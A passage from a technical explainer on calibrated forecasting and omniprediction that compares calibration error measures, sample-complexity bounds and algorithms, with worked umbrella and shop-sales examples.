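In the example, the first search finds nothing, and recalibration changes every forecast to 0.5. The next round of searches moves the forecast close to one third of the number of ones. That forecast is calibrated, since the third bit is 1 in a third of the cases with a single one and in two thirds of the cases with two. Post-processing it for accuracy gives the rule that is right 75% of the time. The two corrections reduce the squared error from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to about 0.167.

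The procedure must stop because both corrections bring p closer to p*. Suppose c takes values between −1 and 1, and E[c(x)(y − p(x))] is at least σ. Adding σ·c(x) to the forecast then lowers the average squared distance from p* by at least 2σ² − σ² = σ². Recalibration lowers that distance by at least the square of the ECE, apart from a small rounding error. In the example, the ECE is 0.5 and recalibration lowers the squared error by exactly 0.25. The average squared distance starts at no more than 1, so the search can succeed at most 1/σ² times.

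The known upper bound on the number of searches for the 2021 multicalibration procedure is of order 1/(α²σ⁴). If α and σ are both 0.1, this is about a million searches instead of a hundred, ignoring constants. Both figures are for the worst case, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

Standard software can carry out both steps, though each may have to run several times. Minimizing a convex surrogate can achieve multiaccuracy. For example, logistic regression with a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute weights is multiaccurate to within α. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the weight on c is E[c(x)(p(x) − y)], and at the minimum the penalty must offset this derivative, which it can do only if the derivative is no larger than α in absolute value. Recalibration can then achieve calibration.

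The final predictor usually isn't a linear score, even a recalibrated one. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features whose four combinations are equally common. The true probability p* is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), 0.5 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0). Gopalan and colleagues show that a predictor p that is calibrated and multiaccurate for the individual features must equal p* here. No increasing function of a linear score can equal p*, because the scores at (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same total as those at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they cannot both be higher than the other two.

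### Every loss is a mixture of thresholds

Post-processing picks the action that would be best if the forecast were true, so the user's loss, as a function of the forecast, is proper even if the original loss was not. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, use this to reduce decision OI for all bounded losses to a condition on proper losses alone. Gibbs and Tibshirani also compare the predictor with a class of other predictors, whose forecasts the user would post-process in the same way. Under that comparison, a learner that can perform well on every proper loss can also perform well for every user.

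Every proper loss for yes-or-no outcomes is built from threshold losses. The threshold loss for θ describes a user who acts when the forecast exceeds θ. This user loses θ by acting when y is 0, and 1 − θ by not acting when y is 1. For the umbrella owner, θ = 0.1.

Suppose the umbrella owner can also wear a rain hat, with a loss of 0.025 on a dry day and 0.425 on a wet one. The best choice is to take nothing when the chance of rain is below 5%, the hat between 5% and 15%, and the umbrella above 15%. The owner's loss equals half the threshold loss at 0.05 plus half the threshold loss at 0.15. With a forecast of 10%, for instance, the first term adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 if the day is dry, and the second adds 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 if it is wet.

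The same holds for any finite list of actions. As the forecast rises, the user switches from one action to the next. At a switching point θ the two actions have the same expected loss, so the extra loss from the new action when y is 0 and the saving when y is 1 are in the ratio θ to 1 − θ. Each switch therefore adds a multiple of the threshold loss at θ.

With a continuous range of actions, the sum becomes an integral. For squared loss, every threshold has a weight of 2. If the forecast is p and y is 0, users with thresholds below p have acted wrongly, and their total loss is the integral of 2θ from 0 to p, which is p². For logarithmic loss, the weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 25 times as large at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 0.5. Training on logarithmic loss therefore puts far more emphasis than squared loss does on users who care about rare events.

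Leonard Savage described proper losses in terms of convex functions in 1971, and Mark Schervish's 1989 work is one of the standard sources for the mixture of thresholds. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended the mixture to forecasts of means and quantiles. They also used it to compare two forecasters by plotting each one's average threshold loss against θ. A forecaster whose curve is never above the other's is at least as good under every proper loss. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the user's loss.

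Gibbs and Tibshirani apply the mixture to omniprediction. If a predictor is within ε of the best comparison predictor at every threshold, its excess loss under any proper loss is at most ε times the total weight in the mixture. For a loss between 0 and 1, the total weight is at most 2. Gibbs and Tibshirani give the limit as 1, but squared loss has a total weight of 2. A predictor can therefore serve every user by putting its forecast on a good side of every threshold.

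The mixture also simplifies decision OI. Okoroafor and colleagues show that the learner only has to check calibration errors at thresholds, and Noarov and Roth use the same kind of condition in their algorithm.

### One forecast for two contradictory rules

If a learner tries to serve everyone by fitting the best rule for each threshold separately, the rules may not combine into a single forecast. Gibbs and Tibshirani illustrate this with a feature x that takes three values and a comparison class of linear functions of x.

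At a given x, acting has an expected loss of θ(1 − p*(x)) and not acting has an expected loss of (1 − θ)p*(x), so the gain from acting is p*(x) − θ. The last two rows of the table give this gain multiplied by the share of cases.

| | x = 0.05 | x = 0.45 | x = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| True probability | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gain from acting at θ = 0.35 | −0.005 | 0.33 | 0.015 |
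| Gain from acting at θ = 0.75 | −0.045 | 0.09 | −0.105 |

A straight line crosses θ at most once, so a linear rule can only act on one side of a cut-off, everywhere, or nowhere. At θ = 0.35, the best linear rule acts at 0.45 and 0.85 and gets both positive gains.

At θ = 0.75 the user should ideally act only at 0.45, but no linear rule does this. The best linear rule is to act at 0.05 and 0.45, which gains 0.045 in total. Acting at 0.45 and 0.85 gains −0.015, and acting everywhere gains −0.06.

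The two rules contradict each other at x = 0.05, where the rule for θ = 0.35 implies a probability of at most 0.35 and the rule for θ = 0.75 implies one above 0.75. Gibbs and Tibshirani resolve this using the outcomes of the disputed cases. Only 30% are positive, so the forecast at x = 0.05 should be at most 0.35. At x = 0.45 both users should act, so the forecast should be above 0.75. At x = 0.85 only the user with the lower threshold should act, so the forecast should be between 0.35 and 0.75.

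Forecasts of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 meet all these requirements. The user with θ = 0.35 has an average loss of 0.1035, the same as with the best linear rule. The user with θ = 0.75 now acts only at 0.45 and has an average loss of 0.0825, compared with 0.1275 for the best linear rule.

Following the data in this way never hurts either user, apart from sampling error. If the outcome frequency among the disputed cases is below both thresholds, neither user should act, so the user with the higher threshold improves by stopping. If it is above both, both users should act, so the user with the lower threshold improves by starting. If it falls between the thresholds, both users improve by switching. With many thresholds, there are too many combinations of rules to check one by one, so the full algorithm merges the rules in stages.

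Ordinary linear regression does badly on this example. The least-squares line is about 0.867 − 0.333x, which gives forecasts of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.58. The user with θ = 0.75 therefore acts only at x = 0.05, where positive outcomes are rarest, and has an average loss of 0.2175. Never acting would have given a lower average loss of 0.1725.

The errors of a least-squares line are always uncorrelated with x, so the line is multiaccurate for linear functions. But it is not calibrated, since only 30% of the cases with a forecast of 0.85 are positive. Replacing each forecast with the outcome frequency among the cases that received it gives 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, the true probabilities. One recalibration is enough here because each value of x has its own forecast. With more features, cases with different true probabilities often share a forecast, and the learner may have to correct multiaccuracy errors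 again after recalibrating.

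## How much calibration do good decisions require?

The procedure for calibrated multiaccuracy uses part of its data for recalibration. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what users do with the forecasts. Since 2023, theorists have studied several weaker conditions that preserve some benefits of calibration but not others.

### What a calibrated forecast offers

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calibrated forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half. A user who expects rain whenever the forecast is above 50% is right on 80% of days.

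Calibration means that no other response to the two forecasts would do better than taking them at face value. It also lets the user work out the 80% in advance from the forecasts alone.

Swap regret measures the first benefit: it is the average loss a user could have avoided, in hindsight, by consistently replacing each action with some other action. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no user who acts as if its forecasts were correct has any swap regret. The second benefit is decision OI, which means that the loss implied by the forecasts matches the actual loss.

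A low expected calibration error (ECE) guarantees both low regret and an accurate estimate of the expected loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the regret is at most twice the ECE, and the error in the estimate is at most the ECE. But a high ECE doesn't always harm users.

### Regret about relabelling

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, consider rain forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, each issued on half the days. It rains on 20% of the days with a 0.4 forecast and 80% of the days with a 0.6 forecast, so the ECE is 0.2. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency.

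Other users do lose by relying on these forecasts. Suppose the organiser of a daily concert loses 1 by holding it outdoors in the rain or indoors on a dry day, and loses nothing otherwise. Hiring a tent incurs a loss of 0.39 whatever the weather. At either forecast, the better choice between outdoors and indoors has an expected loss of 0.4, so the organiser hires the tent every day. An organiser who knew the true frequencies would hold the concert outdoors on the first group of days and indoors on the second, and lose only 0.2 a day on average.

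Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if the forecaster replaced each forecast with the true frequency. In this example it is 0.2, the same as the ECE. In general, they prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The CDL can be far below the ECE when many forecasts are each slightly wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each on a tenth of days, and it always rains 10 percentage points more often than forecast. The ECE is 0.1. But a user's threshold can fall between the forecast and the actual frequency of rain for only one of the ten forecasts, and even then the frequency is at most 0.1 past the threshold. The CDL is only 0.02.

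### Knowing the loss in advance

Those ten forecasts are still misleading for planning. A street trader who loses a day's takings whenever it rains, and can do nothing to prevent the loss, would expect to lose takings on 45% of days but would actually lose them on 55%.

Proper calibration rules out this kind of error. Okoroafor and colleagues define the proper calibration error as the largest value of |E[Δℓ(p(x))·(y − p(x))]| over all bounded proper losses ℓ, where Δℓ is again the extra loss when the outcome is 1. Post-processing makes every loss proper, so this is the same as the decision OI error over all bounded losses. (Decision calibration is a related condition for outcomes with more than two values.)

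Threshold calibration is easier to check. For each cut-off θ, we add up the forecast errors y − p(x) for all cases with forecasts below θ, subtract the sum for the other cases, and divide by the total number of cases. The threshold calibration error is the largest absolute value of this result over all θ. Okoroafor and colleagues prove that the proper calibration error is between one and two times the threshold calibration error.

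A low proper calibration error doesn't prevent swap regret, because errors at neighbouring forecasts can cancel. In a simplified version of an example from Okoroafor and colleagues, a forecaster issues 100 different forecasts equally often, evenly spaced between 0.45 and 0.55. From each forecast to the next, the frequency of rain alternates between 0.3 above the forecast and 0.3 below it. The errors below any cut-off then cancel in pairs, leaving at most one, which adds no more than 0.3/100 = 0.003 to the average.

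A user who expects rain when the forecast is above 0.5 is right on about 52.5% of days, as the forecasts imply. But a user who knew how often it rains at each forecast value would be right on 80% of days.

That user would need an erratic relabelling, which might turn 0.451 into 0.751 and 0.452 into 0.152. Proper calibration does protect users against regret about any relabelling that keeps the forecasts in the same order. For a user who acts on forecasts above a threshold, such a relabelling only moves the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, means no longer acting on forecasts in between. If the errors in that range nearly cancel, the outcome frequency there is close to the average forecast, which is above 0.5, so the move gains almost nothing.

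The choice between CDL and proper calibration therefore depends partly on whether predictors make errors that only an erratic relabelling would fix. If their probabilities are mostly too high, too low, too extreme or too cautious, an order-preserving relabelling can correct them.

### Doing better than a fixed action

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a weaker condition than calibration. The U-calibration error is the largest amount, over all bounded proper losses, by which a user's average loss exceeds the loss from always forecasting the overall outcome frequency. If this error is low, every user does nearly as well as with the best fixed action, such as carrying an umbrella every day. The paper proves that a low error is also necessary for this guarantee. In omniprediction terms, the comparison class contains only constant rules.

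A predictor can have a low squared error and still lack even this modest guarantee. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster predicts rain with probability 1 on 20% of days, and it rains on all of them. On the other days the forecast is 0.05, but it rains on 12.5% of them. The average squared error is about 0.09, less than half the 0.21 from forecasting 0.3 every day.

The umbrella owner from the earlier examples, whose threshold is 0.1, leaves the umbrella at home whenever the forecast is 0.05. The average daily loss is 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ignoring the forecasts and always carrying the umbrella would reduce it to 0.07.

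Miscalibrated forecasts can have zero U-calibration error. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who announces 0.25 on every dry day and 0.75 on every rainy day. When half of all days are rainy, no user does worse with these forecasts than with a constant 0.5. The umbrella owner carries the umbrella every day with either set of forecasts and loses 0.05 on average. But an owner who noticed that 0.25 always meant a dry day would lose nothing.

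Kleinberg and colleagues argue that U-calibrated forecasts are as helpful for decisions as calibrated ones. That holds when the alternative is to take the same action every time, but not when users could learn what the forecasts mean. Calibration alone wouldn't help the umbrella owner here either, since a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

### Smooth calibration and noise

ECE can change abruptly when forecasts barely move. If half of all days are rainy, a constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Lowering it to 0.49 on dry days and raising it to 0.51 on rainy days increases the ECE to 0.49, although the new forecasts contain more information.

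Smooth calibration, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced, avoids such jumps. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of E[ψ(p(x))·(y − p(x))] over functions ψ whose values and slopes lie between −1 and 1. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error is within a factor of two of the smallest average change to the forecasts and outcomes that would make them perfectly calibrated. A modest sample is enough to estimate the error.

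The drawback is that a user's decisions change abruptly at a threshold. Gopalan and colleagues compare the forecaster above with one who reverses the two forecasts, giving 0.51 on dry days and 0.49 on rainy ones. Both have a smooth calibration error of only about 0.005. But a user who expects rain whenever the forecast is above 0.5 is always right with the first forecaster and always wrong with the second.

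They build on earlier work that adds random noise to the forecasts before anyone acts on them. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, and the smooth calibration error is s, the regret about any relabelling of the noisy forecasts is at most a constant times

σ + s/σ.

Choosing σ = √s makes the bound proportional to √s. Rounding the forecasts to a grid with a random starting point has the same effect as adding noise.

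With σ = 0.1, someone who follows the reversed forecasts is wrong on 55% of days instead of 100%. The best relabelling of the noisy forecasts would be wrong on 45%, so the regret is 0.10. But the same noise makes someone who follows the first forecaster wrong on 45% of days instead of none. The guarantee doesn't count the information lost to the noise, because it compares the user only with others who see the noisy forecasts.

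### Which conditions imply which

For losses between 0 and 1, the table shows whether keeping the error in each row low guarantees that the error in each column is low.

| Low error in | ECE | CDL | Proper | Smooth | U-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CDL | up to a square root | – | up to a square root | up to a square root | yes |
| Proper | no | no | – | yes | yes |
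| Smooth | no | no | no | – | no |
| U-calibration | no | no | no | no | – |

A predictor whose CDL shrinks to zero must also become properly calibrated, although Okoroafor and colleagues describe CDL and proper calibration as incomparable. This follows because the proper calibration error is at most the ECE, which is at most the square root of the CDL. The proper calibration error may shrink much more slowly than the CDL, however. With ten forecasts that are each 0.1 too low, the CDL is 0.02 and the average forecast is off by 0.1. With 100 forecasts that are each 0.01 too low, the CDL is 0.0002 and the average forecast is off by 0.01. A low proper calibration error does not imply a low CDL, since the forecaster with 100 alternating errors has a very low proper calibration error and a high CDL, and adding more forecasts lowers the proper calibration error but not the CDL.

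A low smooth calibration error does not guarantee a low U-calibration error, and the converse also fails. The reversed forecasts of 0.51 and 0.49 have a low smooth calibration error, but someone who acts on them would do better with a fixed action. The forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 have no U-calibration error, but they are far from smoothly calibrated.

### Omnipredictors that are wrong on average

Omniprediction compares a predictor with rules in a hypothesis class, not with relabellings of its own forecasts. An omnipredictor need not satisfy any of these conditions except U-calibration (if it covers all bounded proper losses and the class includes the constant rules). Casacuberta and colleagues prove this with the earlier example of a forecast that is 1 when the outcome will be 1 and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.75 although the outcome averages 0.5. In the three-bit version, the constant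 forecast of 0.5 is a perfect omnipredictor for linear rules and convex losses, and this predictor corrects it only where it is too low.

The same construction works from any perfect omnipredictor whose forecasts differ from p* by an average of α. Either the forecasts that are too high or those that are too low must account for at least half of α. Correcting only the other group gives an omnipredictor whose average forecast is off by at least α/2. In the example, α is 0.5 and the average is off by 0.25.

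To build this predictor, a learner would have to know the outcomes already, and would then have no reason to forecast 0.5. The example therefore isn't evidence that practical algorithms produce such predictors, but it does show that a learner who wants only omniprediction has more predictors to choose from. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms that aim for loss OI may therefore be giving up some efficiency.

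A user of this predictor gets good decisions relative to the class, but loses other things that calibration would provide:

- **An accurate expected loss.** The umbrella owner carries the umbrella every day. The forecasts imply an average loss of 0.025, but the actual loss is 0.05.
- **Totals that add up.** A hospital that summed such forecasts over 100 patients to plan its beds would prepare 75 and need about 50.
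- **Forecasts that mean what they say.** A forecast of 0.5 always comes before a 0. Anyone who knew this could leave the umbrella at home on those days and lose nothing.

A user with enough past forecasts and outcomes can fix all three problems by recalibrating. Recalibration can undo multiaccuracy, but it preserves omniprediction, apart from sampling error, because the outcome frequencies are the best relabelling for every loss. Calibration therefore matters most to users without such records, like the hospital that buys a risk model without the data behind it. Omniprediction is also most attractive to these users, so the learner has good reason to calibrate the predictor before releasing it.

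### Stronger guarantees that do need calibration

Loss OI, the stricter condition that compares losses under real and simulated outcomes, does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues prove this using a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome. Examples are the concert organiser's tent and a forecast of 0.5 under squared loss.

Suppose the comparison class includes the rule "always hire the tent". Under loss OI, the difference between the tent's loss and the loss from following the forecasts is nearly the same in the real and simulated worlds. The tent's loss is 0.39 in both, so the loss from following the forecasts is also nearly the same in both. This is decision OI, and combining it with loss OI for any other rule gives hypothesis OI with at most twice the error. If the family contains every bounded proper loss, decision OI amounts to proper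 calibration, so a predictor can satisfy loss OI and still have a high ECE.

Multicalibration is also necessary for swap omniprediction, a stronger form of omniprediction. Ordinary omniprediction compares the predictor with one rule at a time, applied to all cases, whereas swap omniprediction allows a different rule, and even a different loss, for each forecast value. Among the cases with a forecast of 0.3, for example, the action based on that forecast must do nearly as well as every rule in the class under every loss in the family, and the same must hold for every other forecast.

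Parikshit Gopalan, Michael Kim and Omer Reingold showed in 2023 that, for convex losses, swap omniprediction is equivalent to multicalibration. One direction follows from the original proof of omniprediction, which treats each forecast value separately. To see the other direction, suppose that among days with a forecast of 0.3, rain is more common when the barometer is low. A rule that predicts slightly more than 0.3 when the barometer is low and slightly less otherwise would have a lower squared error on those days. If the class includes such rules, the predictor is not a swap omnipredictor unless it uses the barometer reading.

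The predictor that forecasts 0.5 and 1 in the three-bit example fails this test if the class includes the constant rules. The outcome is 0 whenever it forecasts 0.5, so always predicting 0 has zero squared error on those cases, while the forecast has a squared error of 0.25.

### Testing which condition users need

Requiring a low CDL is of limited use if nobody can check it, and Bairaktari and colleagues show that the obvious check, calculating the CDL of a finite sample, cannot confirm that it is low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster issues forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, to full precision, so that each occurs only once. In hindsight, a relabelling can replace each forecast with the outcome that followed, which removes all the squared error. Every forecast was at least 1/3 away from its outcome, so the sample CDL is at least 1/9, however many days the sample covers.

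One way round this is to allow only some relabellings. Bairaktari and colleagues describe cutoff calibration error, which considers only relabellings that preserve the order of the forecasts and can be estimated from n cases with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. They object that it would overlook systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. This objection seems too strong, because Hu and Wu's forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 are underconfident, and changing them to 0.2 and 0.8 preserves their order. However, the measure would not capture the benefit of relabelling forecasts in a way that changes their order.

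The other way is to change how people use the forecasts. If users round each forecast down to one of about n^(1/3) evenly spaced values before acting, their regret about every relabelling is at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. The error in estimating this ECE shrinks like n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, users with 1,000 cases would round to ten values and the error would be about 0.1, while with a million cases they would round to 100 values and the error would be about 0.01. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a smoother version, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, with a nearly optimal error rate. It limits regret about all relabellings, but only for users who respond to forecasts in the prescribed way.

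These theorems describe worst cases, so they do not show which condition a hospital or weather service needs in practice. An analyst could test this with records of forecasts, outcomes and users' costs, by fitting two relabellings to half of the records and comparing the resulting decisions on the other half. One relabelling would have to keep the forecasts in order, while the other could assign any value to each group of similar forecasts. If the unrestricted relabelling did no better, proper calibration would probably be enough for those users. If it did clearly better, the result would favour a measure like CDL. If neither reduced the decision loss, recalibration would be worthwhile only if users also needed accurate totals or expected losses.

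## What does serving every loss cost?

An omnipredictor has to match a different rule for every loss, so it might need much more data or a much larger model than a predictor trained for one loss. The first algorithms did need vastly more data. Since 2025, theorists have shown that most of this extra data was needed only because of the methods those algorithms used.

### From trillions of cases to hundreds

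Without a comparison class, the expense is unavoidable, because the predictor has to estimate p* itself. At the classical rate that Gibbs and Tibshirani cite, an average error of 0.05 with ten features can take about 20¹² cases, or 4 quadrillion. (This figure and those below ignore constants.)

A comparison class makes the task manageable. The number of cases needed depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear yes-or-no rules with k features and a constant term, d is k + 1. Finding a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class takes about d/ε² cases. With ten features and ε = 0.05, that is 11 × 400 = 4,400 cases. The error rate is the average 0-1 loss, which is proper, so an omnipredictor for all proper losses must meet the same target and needs at least as many cases in the worst case.

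The 2022 algorithm that alternates between multiaccuracy and recalibration has a bound of about 1/ε¹⁰, far above this floor. It can run for about 1/ε² rounds, and its analysis requires fresh data in each. In 2025, Okoroafor and colleagues reached 1/ε² for a family that includes all bounded losses that are proper, convex or limited in slope. However, their predictor is randomised, drawing each forecast from a distribution that depends on x. Gibbs and Tibshirani then achieved the same rate with a deterministic predictor for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth did so for the wider family in June 2026.

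### What calibration adds

Learning an omnipredictor by first aiming for calibration takes more data than learning one without requiring calibration. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, in the worst case, a deterministic predictor trained on n cases cannot bring both its expected calibration error and its multiaccuracy error below a constant times n^(−2/5). This holds even if the class contains only the function f(x) = x.

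In their construction, x takes k evenly spaced values. The true probability is 1/4 + x/2, plus a tiny offset of order 1/k² at some of the values, and the learner doesn't know which. The argument runs as follows:

1. A predictor that gives several values of x the same forecast flattens the slope between them, so its errors are correlated with x. If it does this for most of the values, its multiaccuracy error is at least of order 1/k².
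2. Many values therefore need a forecast of their own. To be calibrated there, the predictor must include the offset wherever there is one.
3. Detecting an offset of order 1/k² at one value takes about k⁴ cases, because the error of an observed frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Doing so for k values takes about k⁵.

Setting ε = 1/k² turns k⁵ into 1/ε^(5/2).

Noarov and Roth reach 1/ε² by combining threshold calibration with multiaccuracy, so Gibbs and Tibshirani's conclusion that methods based on calibrated multiaccuracy must be suboptimal for omniprediction is too broad. The second step depends on the ECE, which counts the error at each forecast separately, while threshold calibration allows errors at neighbouring forecasts to cancel. The lower bound also applies to the calibration and multiaccuracy errors, not to users' losses.

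*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) settled the best achievable error rate for the ECE version. It extended the lower bound to randomised predictors and gave an algorithm that matches it. The algorithm first learns a score, then rounds it to a grid of m values so that each forecast occurs often enough to check. Ordinary rounding can add an error of about 1/m, so the algorithm rounds at random instead. On a grid of tenths, a score of 0.53 becomes 0.6 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.7, which keeps the average forecast at 0.53. If the grid points suit the distribution of the scores, most of the calibration errors at neighbouring points cancel, and rounding adds only about 1/m². Learning the score adds an error of about √(m/n). Choosing m to balance the two errors gives a rate of n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−1/3) for ordinary rounding.

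Deterministic predictors need slightly more data, about 1/ε^(8/3) cases when the class of tests is small. The known method for learning from that few cases can take exponential time.

Multicalibration needs still more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that it takes about 1/ε³ cases, even if the number of groups grows very slowly as ε shrinks. In the hard example, x takes roughly 1/ε different values, and a small collection of groups together forces the predictor to be accurate at nearly all of them. Each value needs about 1/ε² cases, so ε = 0.05 requires about 20 × 400 = 8,000 cases in total. With a fixed number of groups, the rate falls back to 1/ε². Three overlapping groups, for example, divide the cases into at most eight cells, and the learner can forecast the outcome frequency in each.

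The table leaves out logarithms and factors for the size of the class.

| Goal | Cases needed | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error rate in the class | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Omniprediction, best current methods | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy (ECE), randomised | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1,800 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy (ECE), deterministic | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Omniprediction, 2022 method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion |

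A learner who wants only good decisions relative to the class therefore needs no more data to handle every loss than to handle the 0-1 loss alone. If the learner also wants forecasts that match outcome frequencies in every group, it needs about 20 times as much data at this level of accuracy.

### Forecasting as a two-player game

The fastest methods don't correct one error at a time. Okoroafor and colleagues treat omniprediction as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who looks for the forecaster's weaknesses. Gibbs and Tibshirani give a simpler version for proper losses, which relies on the fact that every such loss is a mixture of threshold losses:

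1. Choose m evenly spaced thresholds and use part of the data to find the best rule in the class for each.
2. Give every threshold the same weight.
3. Take the remaining cases one at a time. From the features alone, choose a forecast whose excess loss over the rules, averaged across the thresholds by weight, will be at most zero whatever the outcome.
4. Look at the outcome. Raise the weight of each threshold at which the forecast did worse than the rule, and lower the weight of those at which it did better.
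5. Save the forecasting procedure from every round. For a new case, pick one of them at random and use its forecast.

The third step is always possible, although the forecaster may have to randomise. If the forecaster knew the true chance that y is 1, announcing it would do at least as well as every rule at every threshold. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some random choice of forecast gives the same guarantee without that knowledge. In practice, the forecaster adds up the weights of the thresholds whose own rules recommend acting, then chooses the forecast so that the thresholds at which it recommends acting have the same total weight on average.

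In the earlier three-point example, the rule for threshold 0.35 is not to act at x = 0.05, while the rule for threshold 0.75 is to act. With equal weights, half the weight is on acting, so the forecast should fall between the thresholds, say at 0.5. The user with threshold 0.35 then acts and the user with threshold 0.75 doesn't. If y is 1, the first user does 0.65 better than their rule and the second does 0.25 worse. If y is 0, the first does 0.35 worse and the second 0.75 better. The average improvement is 0.2 in both cases.

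Only 30% of these cases are positive, so over many rounds the first user loses 0.05 per case relative to their rule, while the second gains 0.45. The weight on 0.35 therefore rises. Once it reaches 0.6, leaving 0.4 on acting, the forecaster announces 0.5 with probability two thirds and a number below 0.35 otherwise. As the weight rises further, low forecasts become more common, as they should when the true probability is 0.3.

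A standard result about this way of updating the weights guarantees that no single threshold's average excess loss ends up much above the weighted average, which the forecaster has kept at or below zero. The difference shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

### Merging the rules directly

The final predictor from the game is cumbersome because computing the full distribution of its forecast for one new case requires solving a small optimisation problem for each of the n saved rounds. Gibbs and Tibshirani's second method avoids this by merging the rules into one deterministic predictor.

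The three-point example only required merging two rules. Sixteen thresholds give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations of answers, so the algorithm merges neighbouring rules in pairs and repeats this on the results until a single predictor remains after four rounds.

Each merge combines a predictor for a set of lower thresholds with one for a set of higher thresholds:

1. Where the two contradict each other, start by siding with the high predictor.
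2. Take the largest of the lower thresholds, θ. Among the contradictory cases that the low predictor puts at or below θ, find the outcome frequency. If it is above θ, leave the forecasts alone and move on to the next threshold down.
3. If the frequency is below θ, give these cases the low predictor's forecasts. Then check the higher thresholds in the same way, from the smallest up, and return cases to the high predictor if their outcome frequency is above the threshold.
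4. Keep alternating until one of the two lists runs out.

The algorithm never has to return to a threshold. If the outcome frequency is below θ, it is also below every larger threshold, so giving those cases a low forecast cannot hurt the users the algorithm has already checked. The proof requires fresh data for each round of merging, but in their experiments Gibbs and Tibshirani reused all the data in every round without problems.

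### The trouble with random forecasts

Randomised predictors are awkward to use because two patients with identical records can receive different forecasts, and an auditor who reruns the predictor may get a different answer. Drawing each forecast once and keeping it would remove this inconsistency, but Noarov and Roth give a simple example in which doing so destroys calibration.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. For the first kind, the predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it outputs 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise. One third of the cases with a forecast of 1/3 are then positive, as are two thirds of those with a forecast of 2/3, so the ECE is zero. If the predictor must instead use one of these two forecasts for every case of a given kind, the ECE is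 at least 1/6. For example, forecasting 1/3 for both kinds gives an ECE of 1/6, because half of all outcomes are positive.

In this example the learner could estimate the outcome frequency for each kind of case, which works for any kind that is common enough. For very rare kinds, choosing a fixed forecast at random for each is harmless because the errors average out over many kinds. The kinds in between are difficult. At ε = 0.05 and the 8,000 cases needed for multicalibration, direct estimates require about 400 cases of a kind, or 5% of the data, while random choice is safe only for kinds that make up less than about one case in 8,000.

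To solve this, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each kind's outcome frequency, which is narrow for common kinds and runs from 0 to 1 for those that never appear in the sample. They then run a game similar to the one above, but allow only forecasts near the interval. The forecasts for a common kind can therefore barely vary, so settling on one of them does little harm. With this method, deterministic predictors match the best rates for both multicalibration and omniprediction. Calibrated multiaccuracy is the exception, since Lu and colleagues prove that randomised predictors need less data there.

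### Simulations and shop sales

Gibbs and Tibshirani tested three methods: the 2022 alternating algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy, the two-player game and direct merging. They measured each method's omniprediction error, which is the largest amount, across all thresholds, by which the method's loss exceeds that of the rule chosen for that threshold.

Their simulation used the three-point example. They fitted the linear rules to 500 cases, trained the methods on separate samples of various sizes, and repeated this 40 times. Calibrated multiaccuracy had the largest error at every sample size. The game did better than merging on small samples, and the two were nearly identical on large ones. A perfectly calibrated and multiaccurate predictor would recover the true probabilities in this example, so the large error of calibrated multiaccuracy reflects limited data and the algorithm's error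 tolerance, not a flaw in the goal.

The second experiment used data from the M5 competition, in which entrants forecast daily sales of individual products at ten Walmart stores over 28 days. Gibbs and Tibshirani converted the entries into probabilities that a store would sell at least one unit of a product that day. Their comparison class was the 43 leading forecasters who had covered at least 10,000 combinations of product and store. They used three days, each a week apart:

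- **Day 7:** they chose the best forecaster for each threshold, using 500 combinations.
- **Day 14:** they trained the three methods.
- **Day 21:** they tested the results on 2,000 combinations, and averaged over 20 repetitions.

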